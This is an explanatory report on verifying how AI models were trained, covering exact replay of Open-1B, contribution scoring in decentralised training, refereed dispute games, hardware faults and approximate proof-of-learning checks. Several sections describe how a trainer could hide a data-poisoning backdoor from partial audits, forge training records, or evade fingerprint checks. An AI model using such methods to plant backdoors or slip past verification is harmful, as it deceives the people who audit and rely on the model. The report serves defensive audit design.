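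For an audit by many outsiders, RepOps currently has the clearest advantage, because it runs on computers that people already own and has been used for a complete pre-training run. CertiSum looks like the better prospect for large models, since it needs neither a fixed order of operations nor knowledge of a chip's rounding rules. An ordinary processor could in principle compute the same exact sums, but slowly. However, CertiSum's cross-vendor tests covered fewer than a million tokens per run, and the rest of the training step still needs functions and random numbers to be handled as carefully as they are in RepOps. If someone can extend Hawkeye from single multiplications to a whole training step, it would require the least from trainers and might even allow checks of runs whose makers never planned for an audit.

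Repeating a training step of Open-1B takes more than matching the arithmetic on a single chip. Each step split its batch across 48 GPUs and then added their gradients together. Open-1B's software fixes the order of that addition, so an auditor's single computer can work through the shares of the batch one after another and add up the results in the same order.

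## Sharing the audit among many outsiders

A single computer can replay one training step, but Open-1B's training took 80,957 steps. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, which is based on rounding logs, one auditor repeats the whole training. Donaghy and colleagues would rather have many people certify a few steps each, much as users of open-source software check the function they care about. This is decentralised verification. Some of the same companies also work on decentralised training, in which participants send each other very different data.

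### What the participants exchange

Covenant-72B is a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers and paid participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In each round, everyone starts with the same weights and trains alone for 30 steps (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each participant then calculates how much each weight has changed. This set of changes, called a pseudo-gradient, would fill 288 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, so participants send only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers. They use 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which reduces the total to roughly 2 gigabytes. They keep the remainder and add most of it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. Everyone downloads the selected contributions, averages them and applies the result, so all the copies match again. The run took more than 3,600 rounds.

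An Open-1B auditor downloads one checkpoint of about 16 gigabytes and the text for the steps in question, then works alone. At 100 megabits per second, the checkpoint takes a little over 20 minutes to download. The audit produces either a set of matching hashes or the number of the first step that doesn't match. Nobody is waiting for the result, so the audit has no deadline, and if an auditor gives up, someone else can check the remaining steps.

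A bad audit report doesn't change the model, and anyone who doubts the report can repeat the work. But a bad pseudo-gradient becomes part of the model, and every later round builds on it, so projects that train in the open put much of their effort into judging contributions as they come in.

### Judging a contribution by its effect

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first tried on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger kept by many computers) that pays participants in tokens. A machine called a validator tests a contribution Δ by applying a small amount of it to the current weights θ and measuring the loss L on some random training text:

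score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

The score is positive if the contribution helps. β is smaller than the learning rate because one participant's update is noisy, and a full-sized step would often increase the loss. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validators could test only five participants per round, and scores from different rounds aren't comparable. Gauntlet therefore turns the scores into rankings and uses them to update a rating for each participant, similar to a chess rating. The 15 participants with the best overall scores contributed to the model in each round.

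Pseudo-gradients are public, so a participant could copy someone else's or submit the same one under two names. To detect this, Gauntlet gives each participant a different portion of the data to train on. The validator then compares how much a contribution improves the model on that portion with how much it improves the model on random text. A contribution trained on the assigned portion should do better there most of the time, while a copied one does better there only about half the time. A running average of these comparisons multiplies the participant's rating, so a copyist's overall score falls towards zero.

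Other checks take less work. In one, each participant sends two values from every block of weights, and the validator uses them to estimate whether that participant's copy of the model is out of sync.

None of this establishes what a participant actually computed. Lidin and colleagues deliberately avoid exact verification because they want participants to improve on the supplied program, for instance by processing more data than it requires. As a result, there is no single procedure for an outsider to replay. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious contributions might escape the scoring, and that one bad contribution can get in before its sender's score drops. A contribution that improves general prediction and also plants a backdoor could still score well, because the backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text.

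Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a related system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that earn high rewards. A single central trainer updates the weights, while outsiders generate the attempts because that step takes most of the computing. Validators check a sample of the attempts to make sure they came from the right model. The outsider supplies a four-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values at each of 16 positions in the text. The validator accepts small differences because different chips round numbers differently. A guess would pass at one position only about once in 600 tries, and passing at all 16 is practically impossible.

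Participants still evaded the fingerprint check. Some wrote their answers with a smaller, faster model and then ran the correct model over the finished text, which gave them genuine fingerprints. Others edited the first few words of an answer to insert the solution. Templar Research responded by also checking the probability that the correct model assigns to each chosen token, since text from another model tends to contain more low-probability tokens. The trainer doesn't wait for these checks, so false attempts can affect one six-minute round of training before the sender is banned for about two hours.

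Gensyn's own project of this type, RL Swarm, ran reinforcement learning across machines on the internet. Gensyn has since archived it and no longer actively maintains it. No official swarms were running in late November 2026.

### What shared auditing can't replace

Sharing the audit doesn't change who can train a model. Gensyn rented 48 GPUs from Google's cloud to train Open-1B and decided what went into the model. Outsiders could take part only after the run, by checking it. If Gensyn or Google had stopped the run halfway, the auditors could have checked only the completed half.

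Decentralised training lets people pool hardware that none of them could afford alone. *Agora* (2026) reports a run in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The system splits the model across the machines so that nobody holds all the weights. Because no one can take the whole model, the contributors can share in its value. This arrangement would make auditing harder, because an auditor needs the full training state.

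The independence is only partial so far. The Agora run also used a small set of operator nodes. In Gauntlet's first run, the validator with the most tokens at stake supplied the checkpoints and the list of accepted contributors, and all communication went through commercial cloud storage. Anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-centre GPUs could join the Covenant-72B run. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this is evidence that decentralised training works, but not that it can compete with the current frontier.

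### How much computing the audit needs

The speed measurements that Donaghy and colleagues published allow an estimate of how much work a full replay takes. A node of eight H100 GPUs trained Open-1B at 42,100 tokens per second with hashing switched off. If one H100 replays an eighth as fast, then:

one GPU: 42,100 ÷ 8 ≈ 5,260 tokens per second
one main-phase step: 4,718,592 ÷ 5,260 ≈ 897 seconds, or 15 minutes
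100 such steps: about 25 hours
whole run: 400 billion ÷ 5,260 ≈ 76 million seconds, or 880 days

The batch size changed twice during training, so the work per step did too.

| Phase | Steps (estimate) | One step on one H100 | 100 steps | Whole phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 1,270 | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 9 GPU-days |
| Main | 75,450 | 15 minutes | 25 hours | 783 GPU-days |
| Late | 4,240 | 30 minutes | 50 hours | 88 GPU-days |

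These figures are based on training speed rather than timings of the audit tool, which may well be slower. Hashing every step would add about 5 percent. The original run used 48 GPUs for 27.8 days, or about 1,330 GPU-days. The audit should take roughly a third less GPU time because a lone GPU doesn't lose time exchanging gradients with other nodes.

With 100 H100s, the whole audit would take about nine days, but most volunteers don't own even one H100. On a computer a tenth as fast as an H100, a single main-phase step would take two and a half hours and a 100-step stretch more than ten days, which is still possible for someone with a spare machine.

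The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor who picks a step at random has to replay about 50 steps on average to check it, which takes over 12 hours. It makes more sense to assign each auditor the whole stretch between two checkpoints, because twice the work then checks 100 steps instead of one.

### Random checks and assigned checks

Suppose a trainer falsified *s* of a run's *T* steps, and auditors make *n* checks, each on a step chosen at random. The chance that one check misses is 1 − s/T, so the chance that they all miss is

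(1 − s/T)ⁿ

For Open-1B, *T* is 80,957. The number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false step depends heavily on how many there are:

| False steps | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 810 (1 percent) | 298 |
| 81 (0.1 percent) | 2,993 |
| 10 | about 24,250 |
| 1 | about 242,500 |

Finding a single false step this way takes three times as many checks as there are steps, because many of the checks are repeats. After 80,957 random checks, equal to the number of steps, auditors would have checked some steps several times and missed 37 percent of them. Assigning each step to a different auditor guarantees finding the false step with 80,957 checks, as long as every auditor does the work.

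The same ratio holds for the roughly 810 stretches between checkpoints. Choosing stretches at random takes about 2,425 checks, or around 2,600 GPU-days, to find one bad stretch with 95 percent probability. Assigning the stretches takes 810 checks and 880 GPU-days.

A trainer could do harm with so little tampering only if an attack takes very little data. Donaghy and colleagues rely here on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At the average length of a document in Open-1B's training mix, 250 documents come to about 340,000 tokens, less than a millionth of the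 run.

How well a partial audit detects poisoned data depends on where the trainer puts it. If a trainer adds one undisclosed document to each of 250 randomly chosen steps, about 215 of the 810 stretches will be false. Checking ten random stretches would then catch the trainer with 95 percent probability and take around 11 GPU-days. So even a small audit is quite good at catching careless or widespread tampering.

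A trainer who expects outsiders to check only a few stretches can hide a backdoor much better. All 250 poisoned documents would fit in less than 10 percent of a single main-phase batch. One batch may not be enough to teach the model the backdoor, since Souly and colleagues did not get their result by packing all the poison into one update. But as in the earlier four-step example, the trainer can record any amount of secret training as the result of a single step. Ten stretch checks would find that step about 1.2 percent of the time, and an audit of half the stretches would find it half the time. For a buyer worried about a deliberate backdoor, the last stretches checked matter just as much as the first.

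### Getting auditors to do the work

Full coverage depends on every auditor replaying the stretch they certify. Copying is easier in an audit than in Gauntlet, because the trainer has already published the hashes that a replay should produce. An auditor can report that the hashes match without replaying anything, and that report looks the same as an honest one.

Money can make this worse. Say that replaying a stretch costs an auditor $50, which is about 25 hours at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. An auditor who gets a flat fee for each report earns the most by skipping the replay. A bounty *B* for finding a false step changes that only if

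q × B > $50

where *q* is the chance that the stretch is false. If one stretch in a thousand is false, the bounty has to exceed $50,000. If it's one in a million, the bounty has to exceed $50 million. The more honest trainers are, the less reason anyone has to check them, and the easier it becomes to cheat. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

One remedy is to plant errors in some tasks. Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed this in 2017 for Truebit, a system for checking outsourced computations. If one task in 50 contains a planted error, the necessary bounty falls from $50,000 to $2,500, and auditors who approve a planted error can lose a deposit. The method fits Open-1B poorly because Open-1B's hashes are public, so an auditor could spot a planted error by comparing the task with the published list instead of replaying it.

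A better fit would be to ask for something that isn't on the list. Only an auditor who has replayed a stretch has the full training state at, say, the 37th step after the checkpoint. The organiser could ask for a hash of that state joined to the auditor's name:

answer = H(name ‖ state)

An auditor can't compute this from the published hashes or from another auditor's answer, because the name is different. A second auditor who has replayed the same stretch can calculate what the first one's answer should be. The organiser can then pay for completed work whether or not it turns up fraud, which removes the dilemma. Replaying each stretch twice doubles the computation to about 1,760 GPU-days, and two auditors could still cheat if one gave the other a copy of the state.

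The remaining problem is auditors who work for the trainer, since a trainer can open hundreds of accounts and have them certify everything. Bittensor has faced a similar problem. Participants in its original design rated each other, and *PoGO* (2025) points out that a dishonest group could inflate each other's scores. Gauntlet discourages extra accounts by squaring scores before it divides up the reward. If one participant earns a score of 10 with ten GPUs, the square is 100, but if the GPUs are split among ten accounts that score 1 each, the squares add up to only 10. This discourages people who want the reward, but it wouldn't deter a trainer who is willing to lose money to hide a backdoor.

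Unlike in a vote, a thousand false approvals can't cancel out one genuine mismatch under exact replay, because anyone can repeat the disputed step and see who is right. Fake auditors do harm by making a stretch look finished, so that honest people move on to another one. An organiser can limit this by assigning each stretch to several auditors at random, after the trainer has published the hashes and with random numbers that the trainer can't influence. If the trainer controls 30 percent of the accounts and each stretch goes to three accounts chosen at random, the chance that only the trainer's accounts check a false stretch is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. Three rounds of assigned checks take about 2,640 GPU-days, almost exactly what random selection needs for 95 percent confidence when every auditor is honest.

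Deposits make fake accounts more expensive, but a rich trainer can afford them. Auditors with a reputation to lose, such as universities or rival companies, seem a stronger safeguard for the parts of the training run that someone cares about most. A person who trusts none of these auditors can rely only on their own checks.

Honest auditors can also raise false alarms by running the wrong version of the software. Version 0.6.0 of Gensyn's tool for running finished models reproducibly changed the exact bits that one operation produces. Gensyn warns that some records made with the previous version may fail verification in the current one. An audit that lasts years needs to keep the original version available, or software changes will cause a growing number of mismatches that have nothing to do with the trainer.

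### The public audit of Open-1B so far

There is no known public count of the Open-1B steps that outsiders have certified. Donaghy and colleagues link to an audit app but report no results from independent auditors, and they don't set out rules for assigning steps, paying auditors or confirming that someone did the work. Gensyn, which trained the model, ran the only repeated steps they report. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each restarted from an earlier checkpoint, and Gensyn compared the hashes of the steps it ran twice. This is useful evidence that the training repeats, but it isn't an independent check.

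Gensyn's home page, *machines that predict the future*, mentioned neither Open-1B nor its audit in mid-November 2026, about two months after the release. Its recent news was mostly about prediction markets. Outsiders may have replayed many steps by then and told no one. Without a public tally, a new volunteer can't tell which of the 810 stretches still need checking and would have to pick one at random.

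## Settling a disagreement about a training step

Suppose an auditor loads Open-1B's checkpoint for step 4,200 and replays the training from there. The next 36 steps match the published hashes, but step 4,237 does not. The trainer's record may be false, or the auditor's computer may have made an error. Anyone else can replay the step to find out, but that takes about 15 minutes on an H100 and requires a 16-gigabyte training state. Larger models take longer and have larger states. A referee may have only a laptop, or may be a program on a blockchain that can do very little arithmetic. In refereed delegation, the two parties narrow their dispute to one operation small enough for such a referee to compute.

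### Narrowing the dispute to one step

The verification game in Teutsch and Reitwießner's *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017) works for any computation that passes through a series of states. The two parties agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. In the simplest version, each gives the referee a hash of the state halfway through. If the hashes match, the parties search the second half for the disagreement; otherwise they search the first. They repeat this until they reach a single step where they agree on the state before it but not the state after it, so at most one of them can have computed that step correctly.

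For Open-1B's 80,957 steps, this takes at most 17 rounds, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. If the parties compare 100 evenly spaced hashes per round, three rounds are enough. A party who misses a deadline loses, since otherwise a dishonest trainer could block the game by staying silent. Srivastava and colleagues, who adapted the game to model training, also fail a trainer who refuses to reveal a value.

Open-1B's auditors can skip these rounds. Gensyn published a hash for every step, so the first mismatch in the list is the disputed step.

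Checking that one step is harder in training than in the computations Teutsch and Reitwießner considered. Their referees run one instruction of a simple simulated processor. The instruction uses only a few memory cells, and the parties supply the contents of those cells along with Merkle proofs. But a training step changes nearly every weight. In the main phase of Open-1B's training, each step split its batch into 288 smaller ones and ran them through 24 layers, which took more than 120,000 large matrix multiplications.

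### How Verde finds the disputed operation

Verde, a protocol that Arun and colleagues published in 2025, adds a second search inside the disputed step. In their setup, a client gives the same job to two or more computing providers and compares the results. For a public model, the trainer and an auditor can take the providers' places.

The first search finds the step. Arun and colleagues avoid hashing every state because it takes time. On an Apple M3 chip, hashing the weights and optimiser values took about 2.5 seconds for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with eight billion. Each party instead saves *N* checkpoints during training and compares their hashes with the other party's. Both then rerun only the stretch where they first differ, saving *N* more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they reach a single step. The share of the training that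 they have to rerun is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

That is 5.3 percent for 20 checkpoints and 1 percent for 100, but more checkpoints need more storage. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take 32 gigabytes in FP32, so 20 copies take 640 gigabytes and 100 copies take 3.2 terabytes. Saving the optimiser's two averages as well triples both figures.

The second search treats the training step as a graph of operations. Each operation takes in one or more arrays of numbers and produces others, which later operations use. The graph covers the model's predictions, the gradient calculation and the optimiser's update. Both parties list the operations in the same order and write a record for each one, containing:

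- the operation and its settings
- the operations that supply its inputs and use its outputs
- a hash of every input
- a hash of every output

Each party hashes its records and sends the list of hashes to the referee, who looks for the first difference between the lists. To prevent a dishonest party from inventing a new list at this point, Verde uses the root of a Merkle tree built from the same records as the commitment in the first search. The referee recomputes the root from each list and rejects any list whose root doesn't match the party's earlier commitment.

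The parties then reveal their full records for the disputed operation. If the records name different operations or connections, the referee checks them against the agreed model design. If the hashes of an input differ, the referee traces that input to its source. If it came from an earlier operation, its hash is already in a record that both parties accept. If it came from the starting state or the training data, the honest party can supply a Merkle proof. The referee has to compute the operation only when both parties give the same inputs but different outputs.

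### A dispute over one matrix multiplication

Take a model with two weights, w = (1, 1), and a batch of two examples. The examples are the rows of a matrix X, (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the correct answers are t = (4, 5). The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and the learning rate is 0.1. The trainer has altered the result of the third operation, which multiplies Xᵀ (X with its rows and columns swapped) by the errors:

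| Operation | Auditor's result | Trainer's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predictions: y = Xw | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| 2. Errors: e = y − t | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| 3. Gradient: g = Xᵀe | (−4, −3) | (−4, −8) |
| 4. New weights: w − 0.1g | (1.4, 1.3) | (1.4, 1.8) |

The two parties' records first differ at the third operation. Both list the same inputs for it, so the referee asks for X and e, checks them against the agreed hashes and does the multiplication. The second number in the gradient is 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −3, so the auditor is right. The fourth records also differ, but the trainer's arithmetic in that operation is correct for the false gradient, so a referee who checked only that operation would have found nothing wrong.

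If the trainer had secretly changed the training data instead, the first difference would be the hash of X in operation 1. A Merkle proof against the committed dataset would settle the dispute without any arithmetic.

A referee who can't compute a whole matrix multiplication can narrow the dispute further. In an example from Teutsch and Reitwießner, the challenger picks one wrong number in the trainer's result, −8, and publishes 0, −2 and −3 as the running totals of the sum behind it. The referee checks that the totals start at 0 and don't end at −8. The trainer must then point to a mistake in one of the additions, and loses because there isn't one. Even if the sum had thousands of terms, the referee would check only one multiplication and one addition.

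### Verde's assumption and its overheads

Verde guarantees a correct result if at least one party is honest. With more than two parties, the referee can settle their disputes in pairs, like a knockout tournament. If all of them are dishonest, the last one left wins with a false result, and if they all submit the same false result, there is no dispute. Arun and colleagues warn about parties that collude or share a source of errors, such as the same data centre. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider it unrealistic to count on an unpaid honest volunteer in a large public system, so their design pays people to check. For Open-1B, the assumption is that every stretch between checkpoints has at least one honest auditor.

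The referee needs the graph, the starting weights, access to the training data, the parties' hashes and the inputs to the disputed operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that computing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The largest operation in most language models is part of attention, and it splits into pieces that each need only a few dozen megabytes of memory.

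They give no timings for a complete dispute. Their benchmarks instead measure how much RepOps, the arithmetic library that all the parties must use, slows down the work compared with standard software in FP32:

| Model | NVIDIA GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
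| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The paper's introduction gives the overhead as below 30 percent for large matrix multiplications, but the measurements later in the paper level off at about 35 percent on the T4 and 60 to 70 percent on the RTX 3090.

At least two parties have to do the full training run, and for a public model the second run serves as the audit. Training the smaller Llama model on A100s therefore takes 2 × 1.67, or about 3.3, times as much computing as one ordinary run. On T4s it takes about 9.5 times as much. A dispute also requires rerunning a few percent of the training.

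In their summary for Gensyn, Arun and colleagues suggest that the referee could be a jury or a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). The smart contract is further from being practical, because Ethereum's virtual machine has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

### Why two honest parties must get the same bits

Refereed delegation treats any difference in results as proof that somebody is wrong. But with ordinary software, an honest trainer and an honest auditor who use different GPUs would get different results from the first step. The search would lead them to a harmless rounding difference, and the referee might then reject an honest result. For example, a referee who adds numbers from left to right would rule against an honest party whose GPU added them in another order.

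Rounding differences would also make real tampering harder to find. The search ends at a single disputed operation, so a rounding difference in step 1 would hide a backdoor that the trainer planted in step 50,000. The game therefore needs RepOps, a rounding log or some other way to make honest results identical. *TAO* (2025) keeps the search but allows each operation a margin of error, so someone has to decide how large an error an honest party could make.

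### When a chip makes the mistake

Even with identical software, a hardware fault can give an honest party the wrong bits. In silent data corruption, a chip computes something incorrectly and reports no error. The cause may be a manufacturing defect, ageing or, more rarely, radiation. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch mistakes in the arithmetic, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*.

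These faults occur regularly in large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini, and Meta's report of six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. Meta's figure works out to one interruption per 144,000 GPU-days. At that rate, a run of Open-1B's size, about 1,330 GPU-days, would have roughly a 1 percent chance of an interruption. The true risk is probably higher, because these reports include only the faults that someone noticed.

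Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, pairing each with a healthy machine running the same training. Healthy machines always produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from a fault. On the worst machine, about 3 percent of the numbers output by the attention layers were wrong on average. On another, the average error rate was below one in 100 trillion. Errors often came in bursts separated by long periods of correct work. Three machines produced no errors in this test but did in a later one.

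The same study shows why a trainer can miss the problem. The largest error in a step's gradient was about 5 percent of the gradient's size, and during pre-training the loss on faulty machines stayed close to the loss on healthy ones, even though the weights drifted apart. When Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits while training a model with 60 million parameters, all the affected runs ended with different weights from the fault-free run, though most had nearly the same loss. Comparing hashes would reveal faults that the loss curve doesn't show.

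### Telling a fault from a false claim

An auditor who finds a mismatch should first repeat the step on the same machine. If the hash changes between attempts, the machine or its software is unreliable. If it stays the same, the machine could still be faulty, because a circuit permanently stuck at 0 or 1 can produce the same wrong answer every time. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these stuck circuits from defects that appear only at certain voltages or clock speeds.

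The next test is to repeat the step on other machines, preferably of a different type. If a laptop's processor and a GPU elsewhere produce the same hash as the auditor's machine, the auditor's hardware is almost certainly fine, because unrelated faults would almost never produce the same wrong state. The trainer's record must then be wrong, assuming everyone used the right software version.

Replaying the step again can't show why the record is wrong. If a GPU in the trainer's cluster corrupted step 4,237, the trainer would have continued from the corrupted state without noticing, and every later step would be correct given the state before it. Secret training recorded as a single step leaves the same pattern. Verde would rule against the trainer in both cases. To defend the result, the trainer has to rerun the step and produce records that match the old commitment, which it can't do unless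 the fault happens again.

A fault also creates a gap in the audit. Unless the trainer kept the corrupted state, nobody could replay the 63 steps between the fault and the next published checkpoint, at step 4,300. A dishonest trainer could train on anything during those steps and blame a fault just before them.

Trainers can avoid much of this trouble by catching faults during the run. Altenbernd and colleagues watch for signs of a harmful update and recompute the latest step when they find them. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, protect the most sensitive calculations, which adds 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the training time. Both methods are designed to keep training healthy, so they can leave small errors that would still change the hashes. Comparing the weights on different machines can also miss errors, because if one machine contributes a bad gradient, all of them apply the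 same bad update and their weights still match. The surest method is to compute every step twice on different hardware before continuing, which roughly doubles the computation.

If a false step gets into the record, other evidence may hint at the cause. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports three million simulator-hours of tests on a data-centre GPU design, which measured how errors line up with the groups of threads that the chip runs together. A similar pattern in the disputed numbers would suggest a hardware fault, although a trainer could imitate it. The trainer could also hand over the suspect machine for testing, but a clean result wouldn't rule out a fault, because three of the machines known to be faulty passed one of Ma and colleagues' tests.

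If someone obtained the secret data, perhaps from a leak, an investigator could add it to the declared batch and replay the step exactly. If the result's hash matched the one the trainer published, the trainer could no longer plausibly blame a random fault.

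## Checks that accept an approximate match

Exact replay works only if the trainer planned for it. After an ordinary run, an auditor can still repeat part of the training and check whether any difference from the trainer's result is small enough to be rounding error. The hard part is deciding how large a difference to accept.

### Proof-of-learning

This approach goes back to proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed mainly to settle who owns a model (*Proof-of-Learning*, 2021). A thief would have the final weights but no record of the training that produced them, and the researchers argued that faking a convincing record would take at least as much computing as training the model.

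The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a signature of that data. To check one stretch, the auditor replays it from the saved weights Wₜ and gets W′ₜ₊ₖ. The stretch passes if this result is close enough to the trainer's own record:

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

Here *d* is the distance between two sets of weights, usually the square root of the summed squared differences. If a model has two weights, and the trainer recorded (1.40, 1.30) while the auditor got (1.43, 1.26), the distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The check passes if δ is 0.1 and fails if δ is 0.01.

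Jia and colleagues choose δ to lie between two measurements:

largest honest error < δ < d_ref

The lower limit comes from repeating honest training and measuring how far the results differ. The upper limit, d_ref, is the distance between two models of the same design that start from different random weights and are trained on the same data in different batches. A trainer's record that is off by that much matches no better than a separately trained model would.

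The gap between these limits depends on how many consecutive steps the auditor repeats. With ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001 times d_ref. Repeating the entire run from the same starting weights and with the same batches gave an error of 0.955 times d_ref, almost as far off as an unrelated model. Deterministic software settings only reduced this to 0.569 times d_ref. The auditor therefore has to restart from the trainer's checkpoints, although in these tests it was often enough for the trainer to save one per pass through the data (390 steps).

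To save computing, the auditor recomputes only the few largest weight changes in each pass, on the theory that a forger's shortcuts would cause unusually large ones. The auditor also tests statistically whether the starting weights look random. On average, ResNet-20 failed that test after seven training steps and the larger ResNet-50 after one, so a trainer can't simply claim that a stolen model's weights were a random starting point.

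### Forged records and the choice of threshold

Other researchers soon found ways to forge records that passed the check, using less computation than training would take. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included most of the method's designers, reduced the computation further in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning behaves.

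For a public audit, the most worrying forgery is one that changes the data. The trainer reports a harmless batch instead of the one it used and blames the small mismatch on rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, cite a proof that such forgeries exist for any threshold above zero if the batches can be large enough. They also test whether the known forgeries would fool a careful auditor, using four models with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters.

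Forgeries usually produced larger mismatches than honest errors did. When a forgery replaced a whole batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in FP32 and FP16, and about 100 times in BF16. The margin was much smaller when the forgery replaced only one example, and in batches of 100 trained with BF16, some of those mismatches were about as large as honest errors.

That last case matters because BF16 is common in large-scale training, where one document is a tiny part of a batch. In Open-1B, an average document makes up about 0.03 percent of a main-phase batch, while BF16 rounding can change a single number by up to 0.4 percent. This leaves the auditor little room to set a threshold that allows rounding errors but still catches a change to one document. It doesn't prove that such a change could go undetected, because rounding errors partly cancel in long sums.

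Choosing a threshold is harder when the trainer and auditor use different hardware. In one test by Suliman and colleagues, which trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, repeated runs on the same GPU differed by about 10⁻⁸, while runs on two types of GPU differed by up to 10⁻⁶. An auditor who set the threshold from runs on their own machine would reject an honest trainer who used the other type. Raising the threshold a hundredfold would fix this, but the check would then also accept deviations a hundred times as large from a dishonest trainer.

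### Testing what a checkpoint has memorised

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents proof-of-training-data, a method for checking the training data directly. It uses approximate retraining only for suspicious stretches of the run and a few random ones, and relies on two other ideas for the rest.

The first is to tie the order of the data to its content. Before training, the trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes to a random number *r* and hashes the result:

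seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

This seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the trainer later swaps even one example, the seed and the whole order change, so the saved checkpoints no longer match the claimed data. The trainer also can't design examples to push the model in a chosen direction, because they have to fix the data before they know what the weights will be when the model trains on each example.

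The second idea uses the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this for an example *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Suppose the loss on held-out text stays at 3.20 between two checkpoints, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.22 to 3.10. M, the held-out loss minus the passage's loss, rises from −0.02 to 0.10, which suggests that the model trained on the passage in between. A sample of passages gives much stronger evidence than one. If the trainer's claim about a stretch of training were false, M for each sampled passage would have about an even chance of rising more than it does for the median passage in the training data. The chance of at least 70 out of 100 doing so would then be about 1 in 25,000.

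The same measure can reveal skipped data. Skipped passages behave like held-out text, so a tenth of them should fall in the bottom tenth for held-out text. If the trainer skipped half of the declared passages, at least 5 percent of all declared passages should fall there. An auditor who finds only 1 percent there can conclude that the trainer skipped at most about 10 percent of the declared passages.

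Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, at 70 million, 410 million and one billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. Testing 1 percent of the data adds only about 1.3 percent to the computing cost of training, not counting any retraining. In the GPT-2 experiments, they simulated four kinds of false claim:

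| False claim | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs presented as one | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No sign that the model had just trained on the declared data |
| Declared data that the trainer partly skipped | Too many passages with little sign of training |
| Undeclared extra data in one stretch | A jump in the weights, confirmed by retraining |

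The memorisation test couldn't detect undeclared data, because the auditor can't test text they don't have. Retraining did expose it, even when the extra data was computer code that made up only 5 percent of the stretch. But the auditor has to pick the right stretch, and the stretches in this experiment were 1,000 steps long. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss small direct edits to the weights, or a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches. They say it can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

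This is Donaghy and colleagues' main argument for exact replay, since a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor. Srivastava and colleagues add that models may not always memorise recent data in the way the test assumes. The data-order commitment also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training.

### Calculating and measuring the margin of error

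*TAO* replaces the single distance threshold with a separate limit for each operation in a model, and derives one version of these limits from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In FP32, rounding changes the result of one addition by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴. If a program adds *n* numbers one after another, the total error is at most

(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

For 2,048 numbers, the limit is about 0.012 percent of the sum of their absolute values. This is the worst case, in which every rounding error has the same sign. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of *n*. The limit then falls to about 0.001 percent, and honest results stay within it at least 99.93 percent of the time.

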